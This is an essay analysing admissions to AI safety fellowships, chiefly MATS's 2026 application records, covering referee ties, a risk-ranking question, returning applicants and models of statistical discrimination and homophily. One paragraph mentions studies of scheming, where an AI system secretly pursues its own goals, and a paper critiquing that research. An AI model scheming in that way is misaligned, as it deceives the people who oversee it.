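A larger pool makes quick tests of commitment more attractive. MATS's 2026 form already had one, the risk-ranking question. According to the unsigned analysis's chapter *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, it was meant to show whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". In a memo mentioned in the chapter, Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively on this. Average scores on the question ranged from 40.5 out of 100 in the bottom fifth to 94.8 in the top fifth. Streams ranked high scorers more often, although the relationship was modest.

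The question can show whether an applicant knows which risks the field takes most seriously, and perhaps whether they agree. It would probably identify someone who has never thought about the subject, or who thinks AI safety is mainly about keeping chatbots polite. It can't show how much an applicant cares, because a person can sincerely rank human extinction first and still take the best-paid job on offer.

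The analysis gives neither the reference ordering nor the scoring formula, but a made-up example shows how different applicants might score. Suppose the form lists five risks, A to E, and the reference ordering is alphabetical. Five risks make ten pairs, and the score is the percentage of pairs the applicant puts in the same order as the reference.

| Applicant | Ranking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Insider who has read the usual arguments | A, B, D, C, E | 90 |
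| Coached applicant who has memorized the answer | A, B, C, D, E | 100 |
| Thoughtful dissenter who thinks that A is overrated | B, C, D, E, A | 60 |
| Newcomer who guesses at random | Any order | 50 on average |

The coached applicant scores higher than the insider without having to believe any of the answers. The dissenter disagrees with the reference ordering about only one risk, perhaps after years of thought, yet scores little better than the average guesser. About 41% of random orderings would score 60 or more. Other formulas would give different numbers, but any formula that rewards closeness to a single ordering will count a reasoned disagreement as an error.

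This is awkward for MATS, which supports research based on many views of the problem. In a 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund and said it treats a range of theories about how to reduce the risk as valid. A defender of the question could answer that the reference ordering may be coarse. If it only puts catastrophes above lesser harms, nearly everyone in the field could agree with it and most dissenters would do fine, though they might not if it ranks one kind of catastrophe above another.

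Asking applicants for their reasons would reveal more. Halfway through the summer 2023 program, fellows had to write a plan that described the threat they were working on and how their project would reduce it. The average grade was 74 out of 100, and fellows tended to lose the most points on those two parts. Some hadn't tried hard because they didn't need the grade. But mentors had rated the fellows' motivation highly, so caring about the risk evidently doesn't guarantee a clear account of how to reduce it.

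### Commitment without membership

Community membership is only a rough sign of commitment to AI safety. Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, and people read LessWrong for many reasons. A security engineer or a civil servant may worry a great deal about AI without having heard of either community. When organizers of the Meta Coordination Forum surveyed AI safety experts in 2023, all 19 who replied were concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. That shared concern did not settle how effective altruism and AI safety should relate to each other, which the organizers also asked about.

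Membership might still help people stay. In the 2024 alumni survey, one person expected being in the community to make them more likely to direct big life decisions toward AI safety, and another doubted they would be as committed without it. But both credited MATS with bringing them into that community, so a program can create the tie during the fellowship instead of requiring it at the start. This doesn't always work, since a third person came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community and became less involved.

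No recent public survey appears to show how many people in AI safety identify with effective altruism. Coefficient Giving's 60% figure doesn't measure this, since someone can take a course that effective altruists paid for without joining the movement. In 2023, Kidd wrote that MATS fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, citing 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" Those answers came from an interest form, not from the fellows themselves. They also show only where people heard about MATS, which will often be where MATS advertised.

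Even a good survey of the field wouldn't show whether programs favor effective altruists. Suppose a program admits 50 people and 30 of them are effective altruists. If 600 of its 1,000 applicants were effective altruists, they had the same 5% chance of getting in as everyone else. If only 300 were, they had a 10% chance and everyone else had about 3%. To tell these cases apart, a program would have to ask all its applicants whether they are effective altruists, preferably after it had made its decisions.

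## The case that reliance on ties shuts out able outsiders and narrows the field

Critics of relying on personal ties in admissions make two complaints that are easy to confuse. They say that able people lose places because nobody in the field knows them. They also say that the field is too uniform because people who think alike keep bringing each other in. Either could be true without the other. A program might reject many able strangers and still admit fellows with very different views, or it might judge every applicant fairly and end up with fellows who all learned the subject from the same few writers.

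### How a program can exclude people it has nothing against

Suppose that 200 insiders and 800 outsiders apply for 20 places. Each insider has a calibrated referee like the one in the earlier example, who gives a top rating to 60% of strong applicants and 5% of the others. The program can interpret these referees' ratings, but it learns nothing from the outsiders' references. One in ten applicants is strong in each group, so insiders have no advantage in ability.

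| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Strong applicants | 20 | 80 |
| Strong applicants with a calibrated top rating | 12 | 0 |
| Other applicants with a calibrated top rating | 9 | 0 |

The program fills its 20 places from the 21 endorsed insiders. This is the right choice given the information it has, since an endorsed insider has a 57% chance of being strong and an outsider has a 10% chance. But 80 of the 100 strong applicants are outsiders, and the program rejects them all even though nobody involved dislikes outsiders.

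Outsiders are shut out this completely only when places are scarce. Only 8 of the 179 insiders without an endorsement are strong, or about 4%, so they are worse prospects than outsiders. A program with 60 places should therefore turn to outsiders once it runs out of endorsed insiders.

If every applicant had a calibrated referee, 105 would be endorsed, 84 of them outsiders. A random draw of 20 from this group would include 16 outsiders on average, but still only 11 or 12 strong fellows, the same as before. A program that excludes outsiders may therefore see no sign of it in the quality of its fellows.

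If the program has a second way to choose among endorsed applicants, it loses strong fellows when only insiders can get endorsements. Suppose it adds a test that 70% of strong applicants pass and 30% of the others pass. About 56 of the 105 endorsed applicants would pass, and 20 fellows chosen from those would include about 15 strong ones. If only the 21 insiders had endorsements, the program would have to accept almost all of them and would end up with about 12 strong ones.

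The same test does surprisingly little for an outsider without a usable reference. An outsider who passes has a 21% chance of being strong, while an endorsed insider who fails has a 36% chance. A program that cared only about selecting the strongest cohort would take the insider. The test isn't especially weak, since its AUC is 0.70. To compete with a trusted reference, an outsider needs a much more informative test or several decent ones.

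Real programs are less extreme. MATS, for example, doesn't fill its places from a list of endorsements. Insiders may also be stronger on average, perhaps because they have had more practice. But even if one insider in five were strong and there were still 100 strong applicants in total, 60 of them would be outsiders.

### When the same score leads to different predictions

Economists have a name for unequal treatment that comes from poor information instead of dislike: *statistical discrimination*. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, consider an employer who can't observe a worker's ability and has only a test score, which is ability plus random error. The employer's best prediction is:

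predicted ability = (1 − r) × group average + r × individual score

Here r is the score's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. The employer can take the score at face value if r is 1, but can only predict the group average for everyone if r is 0, because the score is then pure noise.

Suppose insiders and outsiders both have an average ability of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, but the program has better information about insiders, so r is 0.8 for them and 0.4 for outsiders. If an insider and an outsider both score 70, the program should predict an ability of 66 for the insider and 58 for the outsider. The advantage reverses at low scores. If both score 30, the prediction is 34 for the insider and 42 for the outsider.

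These differences can cancel out on average if every worker gets a job at some wage, but not in a competition for a few places, because low scorers get no place at all. Aigner and Cain call this the "selection-truncation model" and credit the idea to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. They think it applies better to college admissions than to the labor market, and a fellowship is much more like a college in this respect.

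The relative gap also grows as a program becomes more selective. If the program in the example admits everyone with a predicted ability of at least 55, it takes 29% of insiders and 21% of outsiders. With a cutoff of 65, it takes 4.7% of insiders and 0.9% of outsiders. Insiders are then about five times as likely to get in, although the two groups are equally able and face the same cutoff. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, reach a similar conclusion about employers who can judge members of their own group more accurately. When such employers hire the best prospect from a large pool, that person will probably share their background, even if everyone knows that the groups are equally able.

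Aigner and Cain doubted that such theories explain most discrimination in the labor market. Employers who mind risk less can bid for workers whom others undervalue, and a large pay gap should encourage someone to develop a better test. An undervalued worker might also accept lower pay for a trial period. Fellowships have fewer ways to correct the problem. The stipend is usually fixed, so an applicant can't offer to accept less. Still, a program that got better at judging outsiders could admit strong people whom its competitors overlook.

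Judging a stranger also takes time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, recently vetted applicants for his team, Dovetail. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, he says he has to vet someone he has met only through an application, but with someone he already knows, "it's just so much easier". This is a sensible reason to prefer acquaintances, but it would exclude able strangers even if a thorough check could identify them.

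### What outsiders describe

Interviews with 18 experienced professionals give the fullest accounts of trying to enter AI safety. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy, operations and technology, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. The interviewers also spoke to 7 people who led organizations or worked on recruiting.

Nine of the professionals didn't know which signals mattered to organizations. One tried describing their career differently depending on whether an organization seemed to care more about competence or shared values. Another spoke of locked gates and not knowing who held the keys. Seven eventually felt they couldn't keep trying.

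Some of the people doing the hiring described the same problem as the rejected candidates. Five of them independently said that questions meant to test an applicant's values had in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the person had attended and whether they used the right vocabulary. Three organizations had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. A long career may be good evidence of ability, but only to someone who knows how to interpret it, so their difficulty is an example of low reliability in Aigner and Cain's formula.

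Dependence on references may also keep organizations from hearing complaints. One interviewee held back criticism of an organization because they might later need it as a reference, and because it was in close contact with other places they might apply.

The interviews can't be used to estimate how often any of this happens. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had moved into the field from those still trying. And most of the discussion was about jobs, many of them in operations or policy, where a long career counts for more than in a research fellowship for people starting out.

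Employers had reasons for caution as well. One organization received 670 applications for one position. Recruiters met candidates who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their résumés. In one organization's work trials, people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. That result weakens the case for programs trusting outside credentials more, but also the case for rejecting people because their credentials look wrong.

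A former public health official said several people had told her that government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. She answered that public health workers constantly have to make decisions about new problems without enough information or money. If the people she met were typical, some outsiders face stereotyping in addition to any lack of information.

The field may lose practical knowledge when it shuts out outsiders. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends conventional wisdom about how to design institutions on the grounds that this wisdom reflects the trial and error of millions of people. The post warns against deferring to a consensus of effective altruists on such matters. Someone who has spent 20 years in a government agency has seen much of that trial and error firsthand.

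Insiders' stories show that ties give people more than a reference. One organizer of UCLA's AI safety club had never trained an AI model but within six months had a place in SPAR, a program that matches newcomers with research mentors. The organizer credits most of their motivation to encouragement and introductions from senior club members. A friend at the same university spent more than two hours applying to the club's introductory fellowship, was turned down, and went back to ordinary machine learning. Two cases don't establish a trend, but a record of MATS applicants would include only people like the organizer.

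### How a network can keep choosing itself

Soon after a fellow finishes a program, the next program will trust her recommendations. Most of the people she knows well enough to recommend will have come through the same clubs, courses and forums as she did. If programs act on her recommendations, some of these people get in and later recommend others, so an advantage in one year's admissions can carry over to the next.

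*The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets* (2020) presents a formal model of hiring through referrals in which people tend to associate with others like themselves, which economists call *homophily*. In the model, this combination produces inequality between groups, makes it persist across generations, and lowers productivity. Under some conditions, spreading referrals more evenly reduces the inequality and improves later productivity. In AI safety, a "generation" may last only about a year, so both the harm and any improvement could come quickly.

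Enthusiasm for growing the field can strengthen the effect. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, describes the belief that a newcomer can multiply their impact by bringing in "two other people like me". It says that more people would help, but that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. Recruiting people "like me" is also an example of the homophily problem.

The usual reply is that outsiders who get in gain references and can recommend other outsiders. As a rough model, suppose again that insiders make up 20% of the pool, and that the first cohort consists entirely of insiders. Each cohort recommends the next, and 80% of the people insiders recommend are other insiders. The share of outsiders in later cohorts then depends on whom former outsiders recommend and on how many places remain open to people without a recommendation.

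| How the program fills its places | Share of insiders in the long run |
|---|---|
| All by recommendation; former outsiders recommend the same mix as insiders | 80% |
| All by recommendation; former outsiders recommend people in proportion to the pool | 50% |
| Half by recommendation, as in the row above; half from the pool at large | 29% |

In the 50% case, the share of insiders falls from 100% to 80% in the second cohort, then to 68% and 61%. So the reply is right that the network opens up, and most of the change comes early. But half of the fellows are still insiders, although only a fifth of the applicants are and former outsiders show no favoritism. If former outsiders make most of their friends in the field during the fellowship, they may start to recommend the same people as everyone else, in which case the share stays at 80%.

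Filling half the places from the pool at large makes a big difference. Real programs have open applications, and some recruit widely, but a program whose reviewers rely heavily on references may still be closer to the first row than to the last. People also differ in whom they recommend, and in a hiring experiment in Malawi, discussed later, their choices put women at a disadvantage.

### What a uniform field might miss

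Homogeneity would harm the research, because people with the same training may miss the same flaws. Suppose five people check a paper, and each has a 30% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their chances are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.2% of the time. If they would all miss it for the same reason, such as an assumption they picked up from the same course, all five will miss it 30% of the time, and adding more reviewers with the same training wouldn't help.

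Critics within effective altruism have worried about this for years. *We are incredibly homogenous*, a post on the movement's forum, argues that complex problems call for people with different disciplines, politics and life experience, and that hiring and funding often favor inexperienced people who share the movement's values over outside experts. Other critics in the movement concede that working with people who agree with you is efficient, but they argue that it does harm later, once nobody is left to question the shared assumptions.

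Writing from outside the community, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* as an "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, career advice brings in a student, whose research then persuades the next student that the problem is urgent. This account could be accurate even if the community is right about AI, since medical schools also recruit people who go on to persuade others that medicine matters.

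Other critics name subjects they think the field neglects. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued against a narrowly technical approach to AI safety in *Science* in 2023. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar summarizes their alternative as research that places AI's risks within wider social systems. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that a focus on human extinction sidelines the engineers fixing the unreliable systems already in use.

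Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, gives more specific examples, including mechanistic interpretability, the specialty of Nanda's team. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle text, complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. If they are right, a fellow could spend most of a twelve-week program rediscovering something that a researcher from the older field could have pointed out on the first day.

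Another example comes from studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. A paper that Transformer quotes compares these studies to research on ape language 50 years ago, when scientists saw more in the animals' behavior than was there. It warns that a small, overlapping group of researchers wrote most of the scheming papers, and that they might overinterpret their findings because they already expected powerful AI soon. The paper still treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for stricter research on it.

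These complaints bear only indirectly on admissions, though. In most programs, the mentors propose or approve the projects, so a more varied group of fellows would still work largely on the mentors' questions. The choice of mentors probably affects the range of research more than the choice of fellows does, at least in the short run. Astra, for example, could change how it selects fellows and still have many mentors from Coefficient Giving.

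### How closed is the field in practice?

The best numbers on the isolation between AI safety and AI ethics come from Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap!*. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (research on subjects such as fairness and accountability) from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and sorted the authors by their papers' keywords. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within safety or within ethics. If people had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 51%.

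The 83.1% figure seems to leave out the 2,328 authors, out of 4,564 in the network, who had used both safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of links stayed inside the group for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. These two figures combine to give exactly 83.1% if links to authors who used both kinds of keywords don't count. So specialists in safety and ethics do seem to avoid each other, but about half of the authors aren't specialists in either.

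The study also provides little evidence about effective altruists. It classifies papers by keyword, so someone who has never heard of the movement counts as a safety author if they use the right terms. It leaves out preprints and forum posts, where many people in the AI safety community publish. Transformer reports that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has heard safety researchers give three reasons for staying out of academic venues, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

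Defenders of the field can point to its history. Krueger says most academics dismissed work on AI alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Researchers who couldn't get a hearing in universities had to find colleagues and funders elsewhere, and it is a little unfair to blame them for knowing each other. Academic publishing is also slow by the standards of AI. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research. But this history is a better explanation of how the network formed than a reason to rely on it today, when many more people want to join.

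Community members also disagree about many things. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and finds them more divided on important questions than outsiders might think. The interviewer asked them to give their own views rather than defer to others, which probably brought out more disagreement than ordinary conversation would. The field can also change direction. In the week that Transformer published its criticism, Google DeepMind announced it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work.

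These are good answers to the charge that everyone thinks alike, but weaker answers to the charge of shared blind spots, because people can argue fiercely about how to prevent an AI catastrophe without asking whether they have misunderstood the problem. Contact with other fields is more likely to raise that question. In November 2023, a workshop that Lazar helped organize brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, 2024). A two-day workshop is an easier way to hear from critics than admitting them to a fellowship, but a fellow has months to change a colleague's mind.

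Some of the dispute is about what AI safety is for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as safety research. They find this view in tension with how researchers and organizations in the field talk. On the simple view, a program with no fellows working on biased algorithms is missing part of its subject. Others want a narrower definition. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, objects to treating threats to human civilization and the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures as one issue.

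A program that exists to reduce catastrophic risk can reasonably choose fellows who want to work on that, and it doesn't owe a place to every critic of AI. That doesn't justify rejecting a language researcher or a public health official who shares the program's aim but doesn't know anyone there.

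## Do ties predict who is admitted?

Admission records can test some of these claims. If programs favor people with ties, applicants who have them should get in more often than equally strong applicants who don't. The only detailed public figures come from the unsigned analysis of MATS application records. They are much better evidence of who gets in more often than of which applicants are equally strong.

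### Where the MATS figures come from

According to its overview, the analysis dates from 10 May 2026, shortly before the summer program began. It contains 31 short studies of five cohorts and was meant to help plan MATS's next round of admissions. For summer 2026, it covers 2,203 applicants, excluding duplicate entries. The analysis is unsigned, although parts of it are in the first person.

MATS has not publicly confirmed the analysis, but its own pages match it where they overlap. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a program of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the same numbers as in the analysis. The analysis also includes details that an outsider would have had trouble inventing, such as the names of database fields and a fault in the application form, so the records are probably genuine.

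The analysis may be unsound even if the records are genuine. The technical notes to one chapter, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, mention "project memory" and a file called CLAUDE.md, the usual name for a file of instructions to Anthropic's coding assistant. So an AI system probably did much of the work, which may explain why the text and the tables sometimes disagree.

The composite score decided most advancement to the last stage, but the text and table of *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* conflict on how often streams ranked people with low scores. The text describes a floor below which streams ranked almost nobody, and it recommends rejecting everyone under roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of the last stage. In the table, streams ranked 19.0% of the lowest tenth and 30.4% of the third-lowest tenth. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would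 have removed 32 of the 130 ranked people in the table.

Even the number of people in the last stage varies between chapters. It is 804 in the chapter on the selection stages and 1,059 in *Stream–applicant matching*. For the empirical track alone, it is 638 in one place and 791 in others. The chapters probably define the stage differently, since some count anyone with a list of streams they applied to and others use the furthest stage on record.

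The analysis gives uncertainty ranges for most results and lists known faults in the data. It also reports a software error, caught before the work began, that would have left the main outcome blank. The tables are probably more reliable than the text around them. But the analysis makes a great many comparisons without correcting for their number, so a few differences will look real by chance.

The main outcome is whether at least one stream ranked an applicant. The chapter *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is MATS's number for the summer 2026 cohort) treats this as a better measure than offers because the number of offers depends on the number of places.

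### Applicants with a referee in AI safety

Streams ranked 19.6% of the applicants who named a referee at an AI safety organization (49 of 250), compared with 7.2% of other applicants. Those who named such a referee made up 11% of all applicants and 26% of those ranked.

This comparison is a little unfair to everyone else, because that group includes 412 people with no labeled referee, and streams ranked only three of them. MATS collected references in Stage 2, after rejecting 212 applicants in Stage 1, so for many of these people the missing referee was probably a result of early rejection or an unfinished application rather than a cause of failure.

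The next table leaves them out. Its counts come from the chapter *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* in the unsigned analysis, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

| Where a referee works | Applicants | Ranked | Share ranked | Share ranked among applicants with only other kinds of referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organization | 250 | 49 | 19.6% | 8.9% |
| Government or policy organization | 147 | 18 | 12.2% | 10.2% |
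| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 87 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 23 | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| AI or machine learning industry | 324 | 33 | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 43 | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| Other industry | 296 | 13 | 4.4% | 11.6% |

An applicant with two referees can appear in two rows. Another 76 applicants had a referee whose workplace the AI labeler couldn't identify.

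With the fairer comparison, the gap for safety referees shrinks from 12.4 percentage points to 10.7. That is still far too large to be chance, since the 95% range for the 19.6% figure runs from about 15% to 25%. Most other types of referee make little difference. Applicants with a professor of machine learning, the most common kind of referee, have an advantage of less than two points. This fits the complaint of MATS's interviewees that every professor calls their students brilliant, but it could also be because so many applicants have such a referee that their admission rate is close to the average.

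Applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI were the exception and fared worst. This may simply be because they had less research experience, but they also have the hardest time finding a safety referee.

#### The error about government referees

In the chapter's table, streams ranked 12.2% of applicants with a government or policy referee and 8.3% of all other applicants. Only applicants with an "other industry" referee were ranked less often than applicants without that type of referee. The chapter's text nevertheless lists government and policy referees among the types associated with a lower chance of being ranked, and the analysis's summary, *10.0 process & design questions*, repeats the claim.

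The text suggests two reasons for the supposed disadvantage. The first is that these applicants cluster in policy tracks, where streams rank fewer people. This makes the real figure more impressive, because *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that streams ranked only 6.7% of applicants in each of the two policy and governance tracks. The second is that having a government referee may suggest that an applicant is less focused on AI safety.

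With 147 applicants, the advantage could easily be due to chance, but nothing in the table supports a disadvantage. The mistake could do harm because a reviewer who read only the summary might start to mark down references from public officials.

#### A strong sign that few people have

In the last empirical stage, having a safety referee predicted selection with an AUC of only 0.568 (95% range 0.533 to 0.607), even though applicants with one were more than twice as likely to be selected. The AUC can be this low because it measures how well a predictor ranks all applicants, and most applicants don't have a safety referee.

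For a yes-or-no sign, the AUC has a simple formula:

AUC = 0.5 + (share of selected applicants with the sign − share of unselected applicants with it) / 2

Among all 2,203 applicants, 25.9% of those ranked by a stream had a safety referee, compared with 10.0% of the others. Predicting who was ranked from whether they had a safety referee therefore gives an AUC of 0.5 + 0.159 / 2, or about 0.58. About three quarters of the ranked applicants had no safety referee, so this predictor can't distinguish them from unranked applicants who also had none.

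A safety referee is thus far from a requirement, though the figures leave room for a real advantage.

In the last stage, a model that used all the types of referee and the number of referees reached an AUC of 0.629, compared with 0.678 for the composite score. The comparison favors references, because the model used nine variables and the composite is a single number. Some of the 0.629 may also reflect whether people finished their applications.

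### Why the gap is not the effect of the reference

An applicant who has a safety researcher as a referee has usually worked with that researcher. The work teaches skills, gives the applicant something to write about, and may lead to a paper. MATS's scoring also gives more weight to experience close to a stream's topic. A stream could prefer such applicants for these reasons without reading their references.

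An invented example shows that this could account for the whole difference. Suppose reviewers never look at references. Suppose also that half of the applicants with a safety referee have done good safety research, compared with one in ten of the others, and that streams rank 35% of people with such research and 4% of people without it.

| | With a safety referee | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Have done good safety research | 50% | 10% |
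| Share ranked | 0.50 × 35% + 0.50 × 4% = 19.5% | 0.10 × 35% + 0.90 × 4% = 7.1% |

These shares are almost exactly the real ones (19.6% and 7.2%), even though references have no influence in the example. The real streams could read the references and probably didn't always ignore them, but we can't infer from the size of the gap how much the references mattered.

A better test would compare applicants with and without a safety referee who were in the same track and had the same composite score. The analysis doesn't do this. Its statistical model includes only facts about references, so its conclusion that references add little beyond an applicant's other features is a guess. The records include both the composite score and the type of referee, so anyone with access could run the comparison. It would still leave out information from the streams' interviews and work tests.

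The labels also record where a referee works, not what the referee wrote, so a lukewarm assessment from a safety researcher counts the same as a glowing one. If the argument for calibrated referees is right, these should have opposite effects, and the 19.6% could be an average of applicants whose references helped them a great deal and applicants whose references led to their rejection. The analysis therefore can't test the best argument for using references, which depends on what the referee thinks.

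Some useful connections would not appear under the safety label. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application to the round after summer 2026 by someone with a research background in mathematics and automated planning. The applicant suspects that a published paper with a well-known mathematical co-author helped. If that co-author had also been their referee, the referee would have been labelled as an ordinary academic. Even so, eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them.

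### How the other ties compare

The unsigned analysis has figures for several other signs of contact with the field, which the table compares with the composite score. The values for safety referees among all applicants, and both values for returning applicants, were calculated from the published counts using the formula above.

| Measure | AUC, all applicants | AUC, last empirical stage |
|---|---|---|
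| Composite score | 0.823 (empirical track only) | 0.678 |
| Risk-ranking score | 0.646 | 0.612 |
| Has applied before | 0.609 | 0.585 |
| Years of engagement with AI safety | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Has a safety referee | 0.580 | 0.568 |
| Number of kinds of engagement | 0.525 | 0.518 or 0.572 |

The composite's high figure in the first column is partly circular, because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the streams. The composite's lead is much smaller in the second column, which is a fairer test. The other measures are only slightly lower in the second column than in the first, so whatever they reflect still mattered when people in the streams made their choices.

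None of these measures is membership in effective altruism or the rationalist community, on which the analysis has no results.

#### Counting courses and programs

Applicants reported on the form which kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as structured courses and research programs. The number of kinds had an AUC of 0.525 among all applicants, barely better than chance. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding this number to the composite lowered the AUC by 0.002. Its AUC for the last stage alone is uncertain, because *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* gives 0.572 and another chapter gives 0.518 for the same 791 applicants.

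This is mild evidence against the idea that people get into MATS by collecting memberships and certificates. But the count is crude, because someone who spent two years at a safety organization and someone who took one short course could each tick a single box.

The names of the courses and programs would have been more useful, because some have closer ties to the effective altruist community than others. But the form swapped the follow-up questions, so most of these answers are unreliable except those from applicants who ticked both "research program" and "structured course". Applicants who ticked just "research program" were asked about courses, and those who ticked just "structured course" were asked about research programs.

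Time spent in the field predicted selection better. Years of engagement had an AUC of 0.597, although the chapter on engagement describes it as close to 0.5. This figure covers only the 1,235 applicants who gave an answer the software could read, and leaves out the other 44%. Years of engagement is also a weak measure of personal ties, since a person can spend three years reading papers alone or working in an office full of safety researchers.

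#### Agreeing with the reference ordering of risks

Among the measures in the table, only the composite did better than the risk-ranking score. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants with scores in the lowest fifth and 15.1% of those in the highest. In the last empirical stage, the score's AUC was 0.612, about the same as the coding test's 0.606, though the coding test takes far more effort to complete and grade.

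The table seems to contradict the claim in the chapter's text that most of this advantage comes from the early stages and that the score adds little once applicants reach the streams. The table also shows how many applicants a stream engaged with, for example by inviting them to a work test or interview.

| Risk-ranking score | Applicants | Engaged by a stream | Ranked | Share of those engaged who were then ranked |
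|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second fifth | 438 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Middle fifth | 440 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth fifth | 449 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest fifth | 423 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

Among people a stream had already engaged with, those with the highest scores were twice as likely as those with the lowest to be on the stream's final list. The last column rises steadily, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

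The reason is less clear. High scorers may do better in interviews because they understand the research, or mentors may like people who share their priorities. The tracks may also differ in their applicants' scores and in how often their streams rank people. The risk-ranking score seems to overlap with ability only partly, if at all. Adding it to the composite raised the AUC in the last empirical stage from 0.678 to 0.705, but the 95% range for the increase (−0.006 to 0.062) just includes zero.

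If streams reward familiarity with the field's priorities, scores on the question are a good predictor of who they will choose, whether or not high scorers turn out to be better researchers.

### People who apply again

Returning applicants succeeded 15.2% of the time, compared with 6.2% for first-time applicants. They made up about a quarter of the pool but 46% of the people whom streams ranked. By this measure, having applied before predicted success at least as well as having a safety referee did, and more than twice as many applicants had applied before as had a safety referee.

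In the last empirical stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants, and the 95% ranges (21.1% to 31.4%, and 11.8% to 17.9%) don't overlap. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* plays down this difference. It says that returning applicants do better mostly by getting through the early stages, and that streams don't see the two groups very differently. The ratio between the two rates does fall from about 2.4 to 1.8, but the gap grows from 9.0 to 11.3 percentage points.

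We can also split the advantage into two steps, since 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-time applicants reached the last empirical stage.

| | Returning | First-time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the last empirical stage | 49.0% | 31.4% | 1.56 |
| Ranked, of those who reached it | 25.9% | 14.6% | 1.77 |
| Both steps | 12.7% | 4.6% | 2.76 |

The streams' decisions contributed slightly more than the early stages did. Composite scores can't explain much of the streams' contribution, because average scores in the last stage were almost the same, at 2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for the others on a scale from 0 to 4.

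So the streams valued something in returning applicants that the composite didn't capture. It may have been better research, since a person who narrowly missed a place a year earlier may have spent the year on a project, and a rubric might not fully capture the result. Returning applicants could also have a clearer idea of which streams suit them. Or a mentor may have remembered them from an earlier interview, which would make the advantage a personal tie of the kind critics worry about.

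The form recorded only whether someone had applied before, not in which round or how far they got. If streams mostly favored repeat applicants who had reached an interview the first time, that would suggest either that these applicants had narrowly missed admission or that they were already familiar. If people whom MATS had rejected at the first screen did just as well on a second attempt, improvement or practice would be a more likely explanation.

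This may be the most encouraging result in the analysis for outsiders, because people who know nobody in AI safety can still reapply, even though they can't provide a referee from the field. But it doesn't show that reapplying more than doubles anyone's chances, since people who reapply tend to differ from those who don't.

### One mentor's trainees

The closest tie in the analysis is between a mentor and the mentor's 23 trainees. Of these trainees, 14 had composite scores below the cutoff. Streams ranked 13 of the 23 (57%), compared with 19% of everyone in the last empirical stage.

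The chapter on these applicants, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, describes the composite as correctly identifying the 14 as below standard. It gives the cutoff as 0.00, which can't be right, because the 14 averaged 2.12. Other rejected applicants in the empirical track averaged 1.78, and people in the last stage averaged 2.46. By this measure, the 14 were a little weaker than the typical person streams considered, but not hopeless.

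The most likely explanation for these applicants' success is that the mentor ran a separate admissions process. The chapter mentions this only as a possibility, but the summary of that part of the analysis treats it as the main reason. If there was a separate process, being ranked might only mean that the mentor chose from people they had already watched at work. The chapter also doesn't define "trainee." If the training was part of the selection, these applicants had gone through a much longer test than anyone else, and attributing their success to a connection would be misleading.

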